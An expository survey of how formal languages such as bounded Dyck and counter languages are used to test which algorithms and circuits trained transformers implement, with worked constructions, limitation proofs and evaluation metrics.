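# Formal languages with known grammars as tests of what circuits inside transformers compute

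## Formal languages, transformers and what it means to know the required computation

A formal language is a set of strings defined by explicit rules, such as all sequences of correctly nested brackets. Researchers have trained neural networks on formal languages since the early 1990s, and since about 2020 they have used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Much of the recent work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computation its parts carry out. Researchers in this field usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is the subset of the network's attention heads, layers and connections that produces it.

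When researchers find a circuit in an ordinary language model, they have no known correct computation to compare it with. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained on a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They sorted the attention heads into types by where each head attends. "Induction heads", for example, continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They called every head that fitted no other type a "multigram head", after the common token sequences it helps to predict, and two of these turned out to help match brackets. Heads of the same type also developed alike during training, which gives the labels decent support, but this check compares one measurement of the network with another. Nobody has a written rule for which token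 should follow a stretch of web text, so nobody can say whether a head that seems to match brackets does what a correct solution requires or something that usually coincides with it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that arguing that a network's internal representations correspond to an algorithm requires a well-defined algorithm, and that none exists for most of the impressive things large models do. They therefore wrote their own grammars and trained transformers on strings generated from them. The correct next-token probabilities can then be calculated from the grammar's rules.

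### Languages, grammars and machines

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic definitions from the theory of computation in the form that language-model research uses. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of symbols from it, and a formal language is any set of such strings. For example, one language over the alphabet {a, b} consists of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains `a a b b` but not `a b b`.

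A grammar generates the strings of a language by using rules to replace symbols. Terminal symbols make up the finished string, while nonterminal symbols each stand for a phrase and are replaced before the string is finished. In a context-free grammar, the left side of every rule is a single nonterminal, so the rule applies regardless of the surrounding symbols. For example, the rules X → a X b and X → ε, where ε is the empty string, generate every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Applying the first rule twice and then the second turns X into `a a b b`. The parse tree records these steps. Its root X has the children a, X and b, the middle child has the same three children, and the innermost X has only the empty string beneath it.

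Some grammars allow several trees for one string. With the rules S → S S and S → a, the string `a a a` has two trees, because either the first two a's or the last two can form a phrase. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) assigns each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all rules for the same nonterminal add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of its trees. If S → S S has probability 0.4 and S → a has 0.6, each tree for `a a a` has probability 0.4² × 0.6³, or about 0.035, and the string has about 0.069. Listing every tree soon becomes impractical (ten a's already have 4,862), so ambiguous grammars need dynamic programming, usually the inside-outside algorithm.

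Whereas a grammar describes how to produce strings, a pushdown automaton reads them. It is a machine with finitely many internal states and a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible. To check brackets, the machine pushes every opening bracket onto the stack. At a closing bracket it pops the top item and compares the two. It rejects the string if their types differ or if the stack was already empty, and it accepts if the stack is empty at the end. Here is its run on the six tokens of `( [ ] ( ) )`, with a limit of two open brackets at a time:

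| Token read | Action | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Depth | Legal next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(` | push | `(` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| `[` | push | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | pop | `(` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| `(` | push | `( (` | 2 | `)` |
| `)` | pop | `(` | 1 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| `)` | pop | empty | 0 | `(` or `[` or end |

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. The depth at a given position is the number of brackets still open, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Dyck-(k,D) is the set of Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. The string in the table belongs to Dyck-(2,2) but not to Dyck-(2,1). *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the bound because people rarely embed clauses in the middle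 of other clauses more than three deep.

Because Dyck-(k,D) limits nesting depth, a finite-state machine can recognize it without a stack. With two bracket types and a depth of at most two, for example, only seven different stacks can occur, so a machine needs just one state for each, plus one for rejection. Perfect performance on Dyck-(k,D) is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a stack.

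Counter languages are recognized by counter automata, which replace the stack with one or more integers that they can raise, lower or reset to zero. Dyck-1 is a counter language because, with a single bracket type, the automaton only needs to track the height of the stack. On `( ( ) )`, the counter goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0. Shuffle-2 has two bracket types and a counter for each, so each type must balance but the types may cross. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) illustrates the difference with a four-token string of the form `( [ ) ]`, which is in Shuffle-2 but not in Dyck-2. After `( [`, the only closing bracket Dyck-2 permits is `]`, whereas Shuffle-2 also permits `)`.

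*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) and *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) both study networks trained on Dyck-1 and its shuffles, with up to six and eight bracket types respectively. Although both titles use the word "stack", a set of counters is enough for these languages.

Dyck languages are important in research on syntax because of the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem of 1959. It shows that one can obtain any context-free language from some Dyck-k by keeping only the strings that also fit a finite-state pattern, then replacing each bracket with a fixed, possibly empty, string. Brackets can therefore represent any nesting that a context-free grammar can express, which is why Hewitt and colleagues describe Dyck languages as the scaffolding of all context-free languages. But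 the theorem is about sets of strings, so it gives no reason to think that a network trained on brackets handles nesting the same way as one trained on English.

### What a transformer does with a string

Most of the networks discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the equations that this description follows. The input string is a sequence of tokens, and in a Dyck language each bracket is one token. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. Some variants omit the position vector.

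From there on the network keeps one running vector x per position, and every layer adds to it:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (Most versions also rescale the vectors around these steps, which is called layer normalisation.) Later layers receive earlier results only through the residual stream, so it is the obvious place to search for a variable such as depth.

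Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors at every position, a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them linear functions of x. Position i then scores every position j up to and including itself by the product of its own query with the key at j:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, after one more linear map. When most of the weight falls on a single j, one says that position i attends to position j. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their outputs.

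The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It applies a linear map with an offset, sets negative numbers to zero, and applies another such map. After the last layer, a linear map and softmax convert the vector at the current position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next receives more probability.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) gives a construction small enough to follow by hand. All keys are zero, so all scores are equal and the head averages the values over the prefix. The value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. After `( ( ) (` the head outputs (1 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 2/4, the depth divided by the length. A second coordinate with the signs reversed holds −2/4. The feed-forward step sets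 negative numbers to zero, so the second coordinate is then positive if closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which makes the string illegal, and zero otherwise.

The head recomputes the balance from the whole prefix at every position instead of keeping a running count, because a transformer, unlike a pushdown automaton, has no memory cell that it updates from token to token. A transformer also passes every string through the same number of layers, regardless of the string's length, while the automaton takes one step per token. So we can't assume that a trained transformer uses a stack, even on a language for which the textbook algorithm does.

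### Function, algorithm and circuit

The argument so far has involved a function, an algorithm and a circuit, which discussions of interpretability often conflate. The function maps each prefix to the correct probabilities for the next token. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes this function, and a circuit is the set of heads, layers and connections that carries out the procedure in one trained network.

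A PCFG fixes the function completely. Write π(x) for the total probability of all strings that begin with the prefix x. The correct probability that token y comes next is then

p(y | x) = π(xy) / π(x)

If each of the two rules in the grammar for a's and b's has probability 1/2, strings that begin with `a a` have a total probability of 1/4 and those that begin with `a a a` have 1/8. After `a a`, the next symbol is therefore equally likely to be a or b. After `a a b`, it is certain to be b. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a natural language because, as Cotterell and colleagues note, the true distribution is unknown.

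A grammar without probabilities determines only which tokens are legal. For this case, Hewitt and colleagues define a model as generating a language if, for some threshold ε above zero, the strings in which every token receives probability at least ε are exactly the strings of the language. Two models can meet this definition and still assign quite different probabilities.

The grammar does not determine which algorithm a network uses. For Dyck-(k,D), a network could give every possible stack its own state and look up the next state at each token, or it could store the stack's contents in an efficient code and update them. Both methods give the same result on every string, but they need very different numbers of hidden units. Hewitt and colleagues worked out the difference for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth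 of three, the look-up method needs about 10²⁰ hidden units and the coded stack needs 150.

Transformers can process nested brackets in more than one way. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed two networks. One has D + 1 layers, where D is the maximum nesting depth, and cancels neighbouring brackets, innermost pairs first. The other has two layers and computes the depth at every position, then uses it to find the most recent unclosed bracket. They built the deeper network to decide whether complete strings belong to the language and the shallower one to predict the next token, but either design can be adapted to the other task.

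The language also doesn't determine the parse tree. The rules S → ( S ), S → S S and S → ε generate the same strings as X → ( X ) X and X → ε, but `( ) ( ) ( )` has many trees under the S rules and only one under the X rules. A network trained only on strings gets no information about which grammar the researcher had in mind, so a claim that it has "recovered the tree" needs a reason for preferring that tree.

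Even if we knew which algorithm a transformer runs, we would not know which circuit implements it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on Dyck languages. The networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention patterns differed from one another and typically did not match the pattern that a stack would suggest. Whether two such networks run different algorithms or implement the same one differently depends partly on how finely an algorithm is described, and the literature has no agreed level of detail.

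All of these possibilities produce correct output, so output alone cannot distinguish them. Investigators therefore look inside the network, using probes to read a variable from its activations and interventions to change that variable during a run. The known grammar defines the variable, so they can write down its true value, such as the nesting depth or the bracket at the top of the stack, for every position in every string before examining the network.

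## Working out what a correct model must compute, and by which algorithms it could

Researchers decide which variables to look for inside a network by asking which differences between prefixes affect what can follow. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations complete them into legal strings. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest finite-state machine for a language has one state for each class of equivalent prefixes, including a class for prefixes that no continuation can make legal.

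In Dyck-(k,D), two legal prefixes are equivalent exactly when they leave the same stack. The prefixes `( [` and `( ( ) [` both leave `( [`, so any continuation that completes one completes the other. If two stacks differ, the closing brackets that complete one prefix do not complete the other. For example, `] )` completes `( [` but not `[ [`.

Counting the classes therefore means counting stacks. There are k^d stacks of depth d, which gives a total of

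1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

Dyck-(2,4) has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible stacks, and Dyck-(20,10), a common choice in experiments, has about 1.08 × 10¹³. Hewitt and colleagues give the number of stacks as k^(D+1) − 1, which is exact for two bracket types but too high by a factor of k − 1 for more. Their example with 100,000 types and a depth of three has about 10¹⁵ stacks rather than the 10²⁰ their formula gives, though a network with one unit per stack is infeasible at either size.

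### What a single prediction needs

Predicting the next token takes far less information. In the distribution that Wen and colleagues define, the next bracket must open at depth zero and must close at depth D. In between, it opens with a fixed probability q. The generator picks the type of an opening bracket at random, while the top of stack fixes the type of a closing one. The 31 stacks of Dyck-(2,4) then share five next-token distributions:

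| Depth | Top of stack | Number of stacks | Next token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 1 | `(` or `[`, 1/2 each |
| 1 to 3 | `(` | 7 | `(` or `[`, q/2 each; `)` 1 − q |
| 1 to 3 | `[` | 7 | `(` or `[`, q/2 each; `]` 1 − q |
| 4 | `(` | 8 | `)` |
| 4 | `[` | 8 | `]` |

With k types there are 1 + 2k distributions, so Dyck-(20,10) has 41. For one prediction, a model needs the top of the stack and whether the depth is zero, at the cap or in between. If the opening probability changed with every depth, the model would also need the exact depth, and the number of distributions would rise to 1 + kD, which is 9 for Dyck-(2,4) and 201 for Dyck-(20,10).

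Brackets below the top of the stack do not affect the next token, but they do affect later ones. The correct next-token predictions after `( [` and `[ [` are identical, and they differ only once a `]` is added to both prefixes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that grading a model by its next tokens can be misleading. In their simplified version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 disks high, it picks a legal move in more than 99% of states. They also prove that a model recovers the whole language if it allows exactly the legal tokens after every prefix. But a model that is nearly right about single tokens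 may still be far from recovering the language.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as `( [` and `( ( ) [`, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states, such as `( [` and `[ [`, and checks whether the model reproduces the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The uniform Connect-4 model reproduces none. Both tests need a cut-off for how probable a token must be to count as accepted, and the result can depend on that choice. Losing track of the state is more likely to cause a visible error with brackets than in Connect-4, because a model that has lost track of an outer bracket makes an error as soon as it has to close it. How often this happens depends on how deeply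 the test strings are nested.

### Carrying the stack or rereading the prefix

The memory of a recurrent network has to hold everything about the prefix that could matter later. Hewitt and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that applies to any update rule, however powerful. The k^D stacks of full depth must all leave different memories. With d hidden units of p bits each, that requires

2^(dp) ≥ k^D, or d ≥ D log₂k / p

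For Dyck-(20,10), the memory needs at least 43 bits.

A transformer can read every earlier position whenever it makes a prediction, so the vector at the current position doesn't have to hold the whole stack. It only has to supply the current prediction and whatever later positions will read from it. Yao and colleagues show that storing a number of values proportional to log k at each position is enough, regardless of the cap. However, the precision of each value has to grow with log n, where n is the length of the string, and the running time grows with n² instead of n. In their tests on Dyck-(8,10), which used strings longer than any in training, a two-layer transformer passed 95% accuracy on closing brackets with 30 values per layer at each position. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, needed 50.

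This affects what researchers should expect from a probe. If a recurrent network handles Dyck-(20,10) correctly, its current memory must contain the third bracket from the top of the stack in some form. A transformer can handle the language correctly even if the vector at its current position does not contain that bracket.

### A two-layer algorithm, run by hand

The two-layer network of Yao and colleagues is the best-known candidate algorithm for predicting the next bracket. The input at each position contains the bracket's type, a bit o (1 for opening brackets, 0 for closing ones), and the position divided by n. A start token before the string also has o = 1, so it acts as an opening bracket that is never closed. This makes every count one higher than the depth, so "level" here means depth plus one.

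Layer one averages +1s and −1s, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction, so its output at position i is the level divided by i. This output is awkward to use because the same level gives different values at different positions. A level of 3, for example, gives 3/5 at position 5 and 3/7 at position 7.

The feed-forward step after layer one gets rid of the division. It forms the pair

((D + 2 − level) / i, level / i)

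and layer normalisation rescales the pair to length 1, so that the shared factor 1/i drops out. (This takes 1/i as an extra input, which another attention head can provide.) With D = 3 and level 3, the pair is (2/5, 3/5) at position 5 and (2/7, 3/7) at position 7, and both become (0.55, 0.83). Every level has its own code of this kind. The product of two codes is 1 if the levels agree and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ.

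Layer two uses the codes, written c, to score each position j up to the current position i:

score(i, j) = 20D² (cᵢ · cⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The constants ensure that any opening bracket at the current level scores higher than every other token, and the term j/n gives the latest such bracket the highest score. That bracket is the top of the stack. While the top bracket stays open, the level cannot fall below the one it created, so no later opening bracket can raise the level to that value.

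The final feed-forward step allows opening brackets unless the depth is at the cap. It also allows the closing bracket that matches the retrieved one, or the end of the string if layer two retrieved the start token. Here is the run on `( ( ) [ ( ) ] )` in Dyck-(2,3):

| Position | Token | Depth | Layer-one output | Layer two retrieves | Legal next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start | 0 | 1/1 | start, position 1 | `(` or `[` or end |
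| 2 | `(` | 1 | 2/2 | `(`, position 2 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| 3 | `(` | 2 | 3/3 | `(`, position 3 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| 4 | `)` | 1 | 2/4 | `(`, position 2 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
| 5 | `[` | 2 | 3/5 | `[`, position 5 | `(` or `[` or `]` |
| 6 | `(` | 3 | 4/6 | `(`, position 6 | `)` |
| 7 | `)` | 2 | 3/7 | `[`, position 5 | `(` or `[` or `]` |
| 8 | `]` | 1 | 2/8 | `(`, position 2 | `(` or `[` or `)` |
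| 9 | `)` | 0 | 1/9 | start, position 1 | `(` or `[` or end |

At position 7, two opening brackets have the current level, the `[` at position 5 and the `(` at position 3, which has already been closed. With n = 10, including the start and end tokens, the `[` scores 182.5 and the `(` scores 182.3. The bracket at position 7 scores 180.7, and no other position scores above 172.2.

The correct bracket scores only 0.2 higher than the next-highest one, so an ordinary softmax would give it about half of the attention. Yao and colleagues therefore use hard attention in this head, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Two opening brackets at the same level can differ in score by as little as 2/n, so soft attention can imitate the head only if the network multiplies its scores by a factor that grows with the length of the string. Precision also matters because the margin is so small, and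 they prove that a hard-attention network whose precision grows more slowly than log n cannot recognize even the language with a depth cap of two.

All of this establishes that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question.

### Stack-like attention and the rival algorithms

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had already seen something similar in trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4, using strings of up to 50 brackets, to predict the full set of legal next brackets at every position. In layer two, they found a head with stack-like attention, meaning that each position attended almost entirely to the top of the stack, or to the start token if the stack was empty.

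To measure stack-like attention, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a real stack alongside the network. They checked whether each closing bracket attended most strongly, in at least one head, to the bracket then on top of the stack. The networks passed this test on all strings of the lengths seen in training. On longer strings, accuracy and stack-like attention declined together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher.

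Networks trained without a start token had almost no stack-like attention on Dyck-2, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where their accuracy was close to perfect. So some other procedure is good enough for the training lengths, but it works much less well on longer strings. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets, these networks got only 14.5% of strings completely right, compared with 93.3% for the networks with a start token.

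I think the attention measure is only suggestive, because a network with four heads has four chances to pass, and the measure doesn't test whether the output depends on the attention. Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network can predict optimally with uniform attention in its second layer.

Yao and colleagues' other network has D + 1 layers and matches brackets without computing depth. In each layer, every position attends to the nearest unmatched token on either side, and the feed-forward step marks two brackets as matched if they form a pair. On the string above, layer one matches the two innermost pairs, layer two matches `[` with `]`, layer three matches the outer pair, and layer four checks that no brackets remain unmatched. If a trained network used this procedure, a probe should find marks for matched brackets in its middle layers that spread outwards from layer to layer.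 Because this version also attends to later tokens, a decoder-only model would need a modified one.

An explicit stack is harder to fit into a transformer. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (Li, White and colleagues, 2024) adds one as a pointer to the current top. A push moves the pointer to the current position, and a pop returns it to where it was just before the current top was pushed. After `( [`, for example, the pointer is on `[`, and the pop at `]` returns it to `(`. Each pointer depends on earlier ones, so the network has to compute them one position at a time and loses the parallel processing that makes transformers fast. The stack helped substantially on two of the four context-free tasks tested, but two tasks involving modular arithmetic remained difficult.

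With a single bracket type, a counter is enough. The model only has to determine whether the depth is zero, at the cap or in between, so no position has to locate a particular earlier bracket. The averaging head of Bhattamishra and colleagues supplies the depth, and with r bits of precision it works for lengths that grow exponentially with r.

Separate counters for two bracket types, as in Shuffle-2, give the same counts after `( [` and after `[ (`. In Dyck-(2,4), 22 of the 31 possible stacks contain both types, and for these the counters alone do not determine which bracket to close. The other stacks are mostly shallow, so the counters may still do quite well on a test set with little nesting.

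### What a transformer of fixed size cannot do

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot fully handle unbounded nesting. The paper treats hard and soft attention separately, and the two proofs rest on different assumptions.

For hard attention, Hahn shows that a small share of the input symbols can always be fixed so that they capture the network's attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not depend on the string's length. This applies to bracket strings in which the first 20% of symbols are opening brackets, the last 20% are closing brackets, and up to 10% more are fixed to capture attention. The free symbols in the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on at most c of them, so the network must make mistakes on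 long enough strings, even with one bracket type and unlimited precision.

This argument fails when nesting depth is capped. With a cap of 10, the first 20% of a legal string of more than 50 tokens can't all be opening brackets. Under a cap of D, any run of D + 1 opening brackets makes a string illegal whatever else it contains, and Hahn notes that the method fails for languages in which a few symbols can force a rejection. The network with D + 1 layers shows that the capped language can be handled, which the proof's failure alone would not show.

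The proof for soft attention uses the fact that changing one symbol other than the last changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. If a long prefix ends in a closing bracket and has `(` on top of the stack, replacing that `(` with `[` changes which closing bracket is correct next but barely changes the activation. The proof assumes that the network's output is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the activation. The network must then give almost the same probabilities in both cases, so its average prediction loss stays above the optimum by some fixed amount. This limits the probabilities but not accuracy, since the network could still give the correct bracket a slightly higher probability every time.

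A depth cap does not help, because replacing the bracket works just as well at depth one. The two-layer network avoids the result by violating the proof's assumptions. Yao and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which can magnify differences by a factor of about n and so turn 2/n and 3/n into clearly distinct codes. The hard-attention head violates another assumption, that attention scores stay within fixed bounds. Under such bounds, no single token can receive more than a constant divided by n of the attention. With n as an extra input, the same design can also generate Dyck-k without a depth cap, although Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution.

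Both of Hahn's results concern a fixed network as n grows. For any given maximum length, some transformer makes no errors, but its size or weights must grow with that maximum. Good results on strings of a hundred brackets are therefore compatible with the theorems.

### Choosing a language that separates the candidates

Since these algorithms agree on many strings, the choice of language determines which of them an experiment can tell apart. Distinguishing a stack from a counter requires at least two bracket types. Adding more types lowers the score a network can get by guessing which bracket to close, but it doesn't always make the task harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that on strings of 102 to 126 brackets, their transformers scored 59% on Dyck-2 and 72% on Dyck-4. They think the Dyck-4 score was higher because the training data included strings with fewer types, which gave the network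 simpler examples.

The depth cap determines whether a network could memorize every stack. It plausibly could for the 31 stacks of Dyck-(2,4), but not for the 10¹³ of Dyck-(20,10). Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained on 200,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10), so their networks can have seen only a tiny fraction of the deep stacks. The cap can also rule out algorithms that need one layer per level of nesting. A two-layer network can't cancel ten levels that way, so its success on Dyck-(20,10) must come from a different algorithm.

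Friedman and colleagues and Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, both used two layers with one head each. Both groups found broad attention in layer one and attention to the top of the stack in layer two, as the two-layer algorithm predicts. Sharma and colleagues also trained on harder versions with up to 40 bracket types and a cap of up to 18. The language is still finite-state with a higher cap, and Vafa and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with few layers can represent any finite-state machine. An automaton shortcut therefore remains possible in principle.

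The opening probability q determines how often the hard cases occur. With a cap of 10 and q = 0.5, a long random string is at depth 10 about half as often as at depth 1. With q = 0.3, it is at depth 10 only about once for every 2,900 times it is at depth 1, so failing on deep nesting would barely affect a network's overall performance. A low q also produces many easy pairs. Below the cap, the generator closes a new bracket immediately with probability 1 − q, so at q = 0.3 about 70% of these brackets are next to their partners. A network can close such a bracket correctly just by copying the type of the previous token. For this reason, Friedman et al. and Sharma et al. score only closing brackets that are at least ten positions from their partners.

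Long strings with a low cap on nesting depth put more distance between matching brackets without requiring a larger stack, so they can reveal a network that uses only recent tokens. Tests on strings longer than those in training are harder to interpret, because a network can fail due to how it encodes position. Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. The networks stayed near-perfect when they received each token's position as a single number proportional to its index, but not when they used either of the two standard encodings. The language was the same in every case, so failure on longer strings doesn't show that a network had the wrong rule for brackets.

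The grammar that generates the strings also matters, even if the set of strings stays the same. Hahn uses the rules S → ( S ) S, S → [ S ] S and S → ε, which give the same probability of an opening bracket at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues use rules of the form S → ( S ), S → [ S ], S → S S and S → ε, each with probability 1/4. These rules imply that the probability of another bracket opening is about 0.73 right after an opening bracket, 0.21 after one completed group at the same depth and 0.38 after two. Optimal prediction therefore requires the number of completed groups, which a stack of open brackets does not contain. This did not affect their experiment because they trained the network to predict which tokens are legal, not how likely each one is.

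None of these bracket languages can be used to test whether a network uses dynamic programming, because each prefix has only one possible stack. Such a test requires an ambiguous grammar, but not every ambiguous grammar works. With the rules S → S S and S → a, a string can have many parse trees, but all prefixes of the same length are identical, so a network can predict the next token perfectly just by counting tokens.

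## Testing whether a trained model has learned the rule or a shortcut

A network can predict well because it has learned a language's rule, or because it has learned a shortcut that usually agrees with the rule. Researchers can often tell which by carefully choosing what to score, before they look at any activations.

Loss is the most complete score. The grammar's probabilities fix the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because the next token is partly random. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over whole strings, and calls two models equivalent if they give every string the same probability. The average amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero exactly when the model is equivalent to the grammar.

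Averages can still hide a serious failure. Take Dyck-(20,10) with an opening probability of 0.3, and ignore the cap, which strings rarely reach at that setting. The probability that j complete pairs sit between an opening bracket and its partner is then

Cⱼ × 0.3^j × 0.7^(j+1)

where Cⱼ is the number of ways to arrange j pairs (1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 for j from 0 to 4). Besides the 70% of closing brackets that come directly after their partners, most of the rest are close by, and only 4% are ten or more positions away. Now imagine a network that always knows the depth and matches every pair up to nine positions apart, but guesses among the 20 types when the partner is further away:

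| Measure | Perfect model | Imagined network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token accuracy | 51.4% | 49.5% |
| Loss, in bits per token | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Type accuracy, all closing brackets | 100% | 96.2% |
| Type accuracy, partner ten or more positions away | 100% | 5% |

Only the last row, the long-distance measure, shows that the network can't match distant brackets at all. Someone who didn't know the optimum would see nothing wrong with a loss of 2.88, and even someone who did might attribute the gap of 0.09 to unfinished training. Sharma and colleagues report 98.2% to 100% on the long-distance measure for their basic Dyck-(20,10) networks, using 1,000 strings that did not occur in training.

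Scoring whole strings also exposes the failure. A stretch of 100 tokens contains about two of the distant closing brackets, so the imagined network would make a mistake in most long strings, and most long strings it generated would be illegal. Checking legality is not enough on its own, because a model that only ever writes `( )` would pass. It has to be combined with a measure such as loss, which penalizes a model for leaving out strings that the grammar produces.

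Researchers also hold out strings that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Sharma and colleagues found long-distance accuracy of at least 99.4% on both kinds. If the language limits nesting depth, a network that has learned the limit correctly gives no probability to an opening bracket beyond it. Scoring only the closing brackets avoids penalizing the network for this.

### How a few layers can replace many steps

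The imagined network makes mistakes, but a network can also avoid the step-by-step rule and be right on every string. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out when this is possible for finite automata. An automaton starts in some state and updates it at each token σ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

A transformer could copy this procedure with one layer per step, which would take T layers for T tokens. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, that outputs every state correctly using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. They concentrate on networks whose width grows at most polynomially with T, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer for every string.

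Their first theorem covers every finite automaton. Each token acts as a function from states to states, and a network can combine these functions before it knows which state the automaton is in. Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC. The move s swaps the first two places, and the move r brings the last object to the front. Carried out one at a time, the moves s r r s r r s r give BAC, CBA, ACB, CAB, BCA, ABC, BAC and finally CBA. A network can get the same result in three layers, where each entry below gives the effect of a group of moves on ABC:

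| Layer | Moves 1–2 | Moves 3–4 | Moves 5–6 | Moves 7–8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CBA | ACB | BCA | CBA |
| 2 | CAB (moves 1–4) | | ACB (moves 5–8) | |
| 3 | CBA (moves 1–8) | | | |

In layer 2, for example, moves 1–2 produce CBA, and moves 3–4 then swap the last two places, giving CAB. To get the state after every move, not just the last, position t in layer l combines its own function with the one stored 2^(l−1) positions earlier. An attention head fetches the earlier function and the feed-forward step composes the two. The number of layers therefore grows with log T, so 7 layers are enough for 100 tokens and 10 for 1,000. For an automaton with |Q| states, the feed-forward step needs a width proportional to |Q|².

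Transformers can simulate some automata with a constant number of layers. The parity automaton, for example, records whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and one layer can compute the same result. For the input `1 0 1 1 0 1`, uniform attention gives an average of 4/6, which corresponds to a count of 4, and the feed-forward step maps 4 to "even". The weakness is that, with ordinary units, the feed-forward step has to store the answer for each possible count, so its width grows with the input length T even though the number of layers does not.

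Tracking the three objects also takes only a constant number of layers, because a swap reverses any rotation that it moves past. The moves s r have the same effect as r⁻¹ s, where r⁻¹ sends the first object to the end. Moving all the swaps in the sequence above to the end therefore turns every r with an odd number of swaps before it into r⁻¹. The five rotations have 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 swaps before them, so they sum to −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = −1, or a single r⁻¹. The three swaps reduce to one. Applying r⁻¹ and then s to ABC gives BCA and then CBA, as before. A modulo-2 counter for swaps that sets the direction of a modulo-3 counter for rotations can do this for a sequence of any length.

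Liu and colleagues generalize the idea with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks every finite automaton down into simple parts, each controlled by the ones before it. Solvable automata break down into only modular counters and memory cells that hold the last value written. Each of these parts takes one transformer layer, so the number of layers depends on the automaton but not on T. The automaton that tracks permutations of five objects is not solvable. A transformer of polynomial width and logarithmic precision cannot simulate it with a constant number of layers unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

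Dyck-(k,D) is solvable, but the general construction gives it about 2^D layers, far more than the two that Yao and colleagues needed. Liu and colleagues also found a two-layer solution for a counter that moves along a line with a wall at each end. Krohn–Rhodes theory thus guarantees that a constant number of layers is enough, but it doesn't give the smallest number.

### What shallow networks learned in practice

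Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, including the permutations of five objects, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable and these figures are for the best of 20 runs, so they show that gradient descent can find such solutions but not that it usually does. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks use the paper's constructions, but in a network trained on the line with walls, they found attention heads that located the most recent visit to each wall, as the paper's two-layer solution requires.

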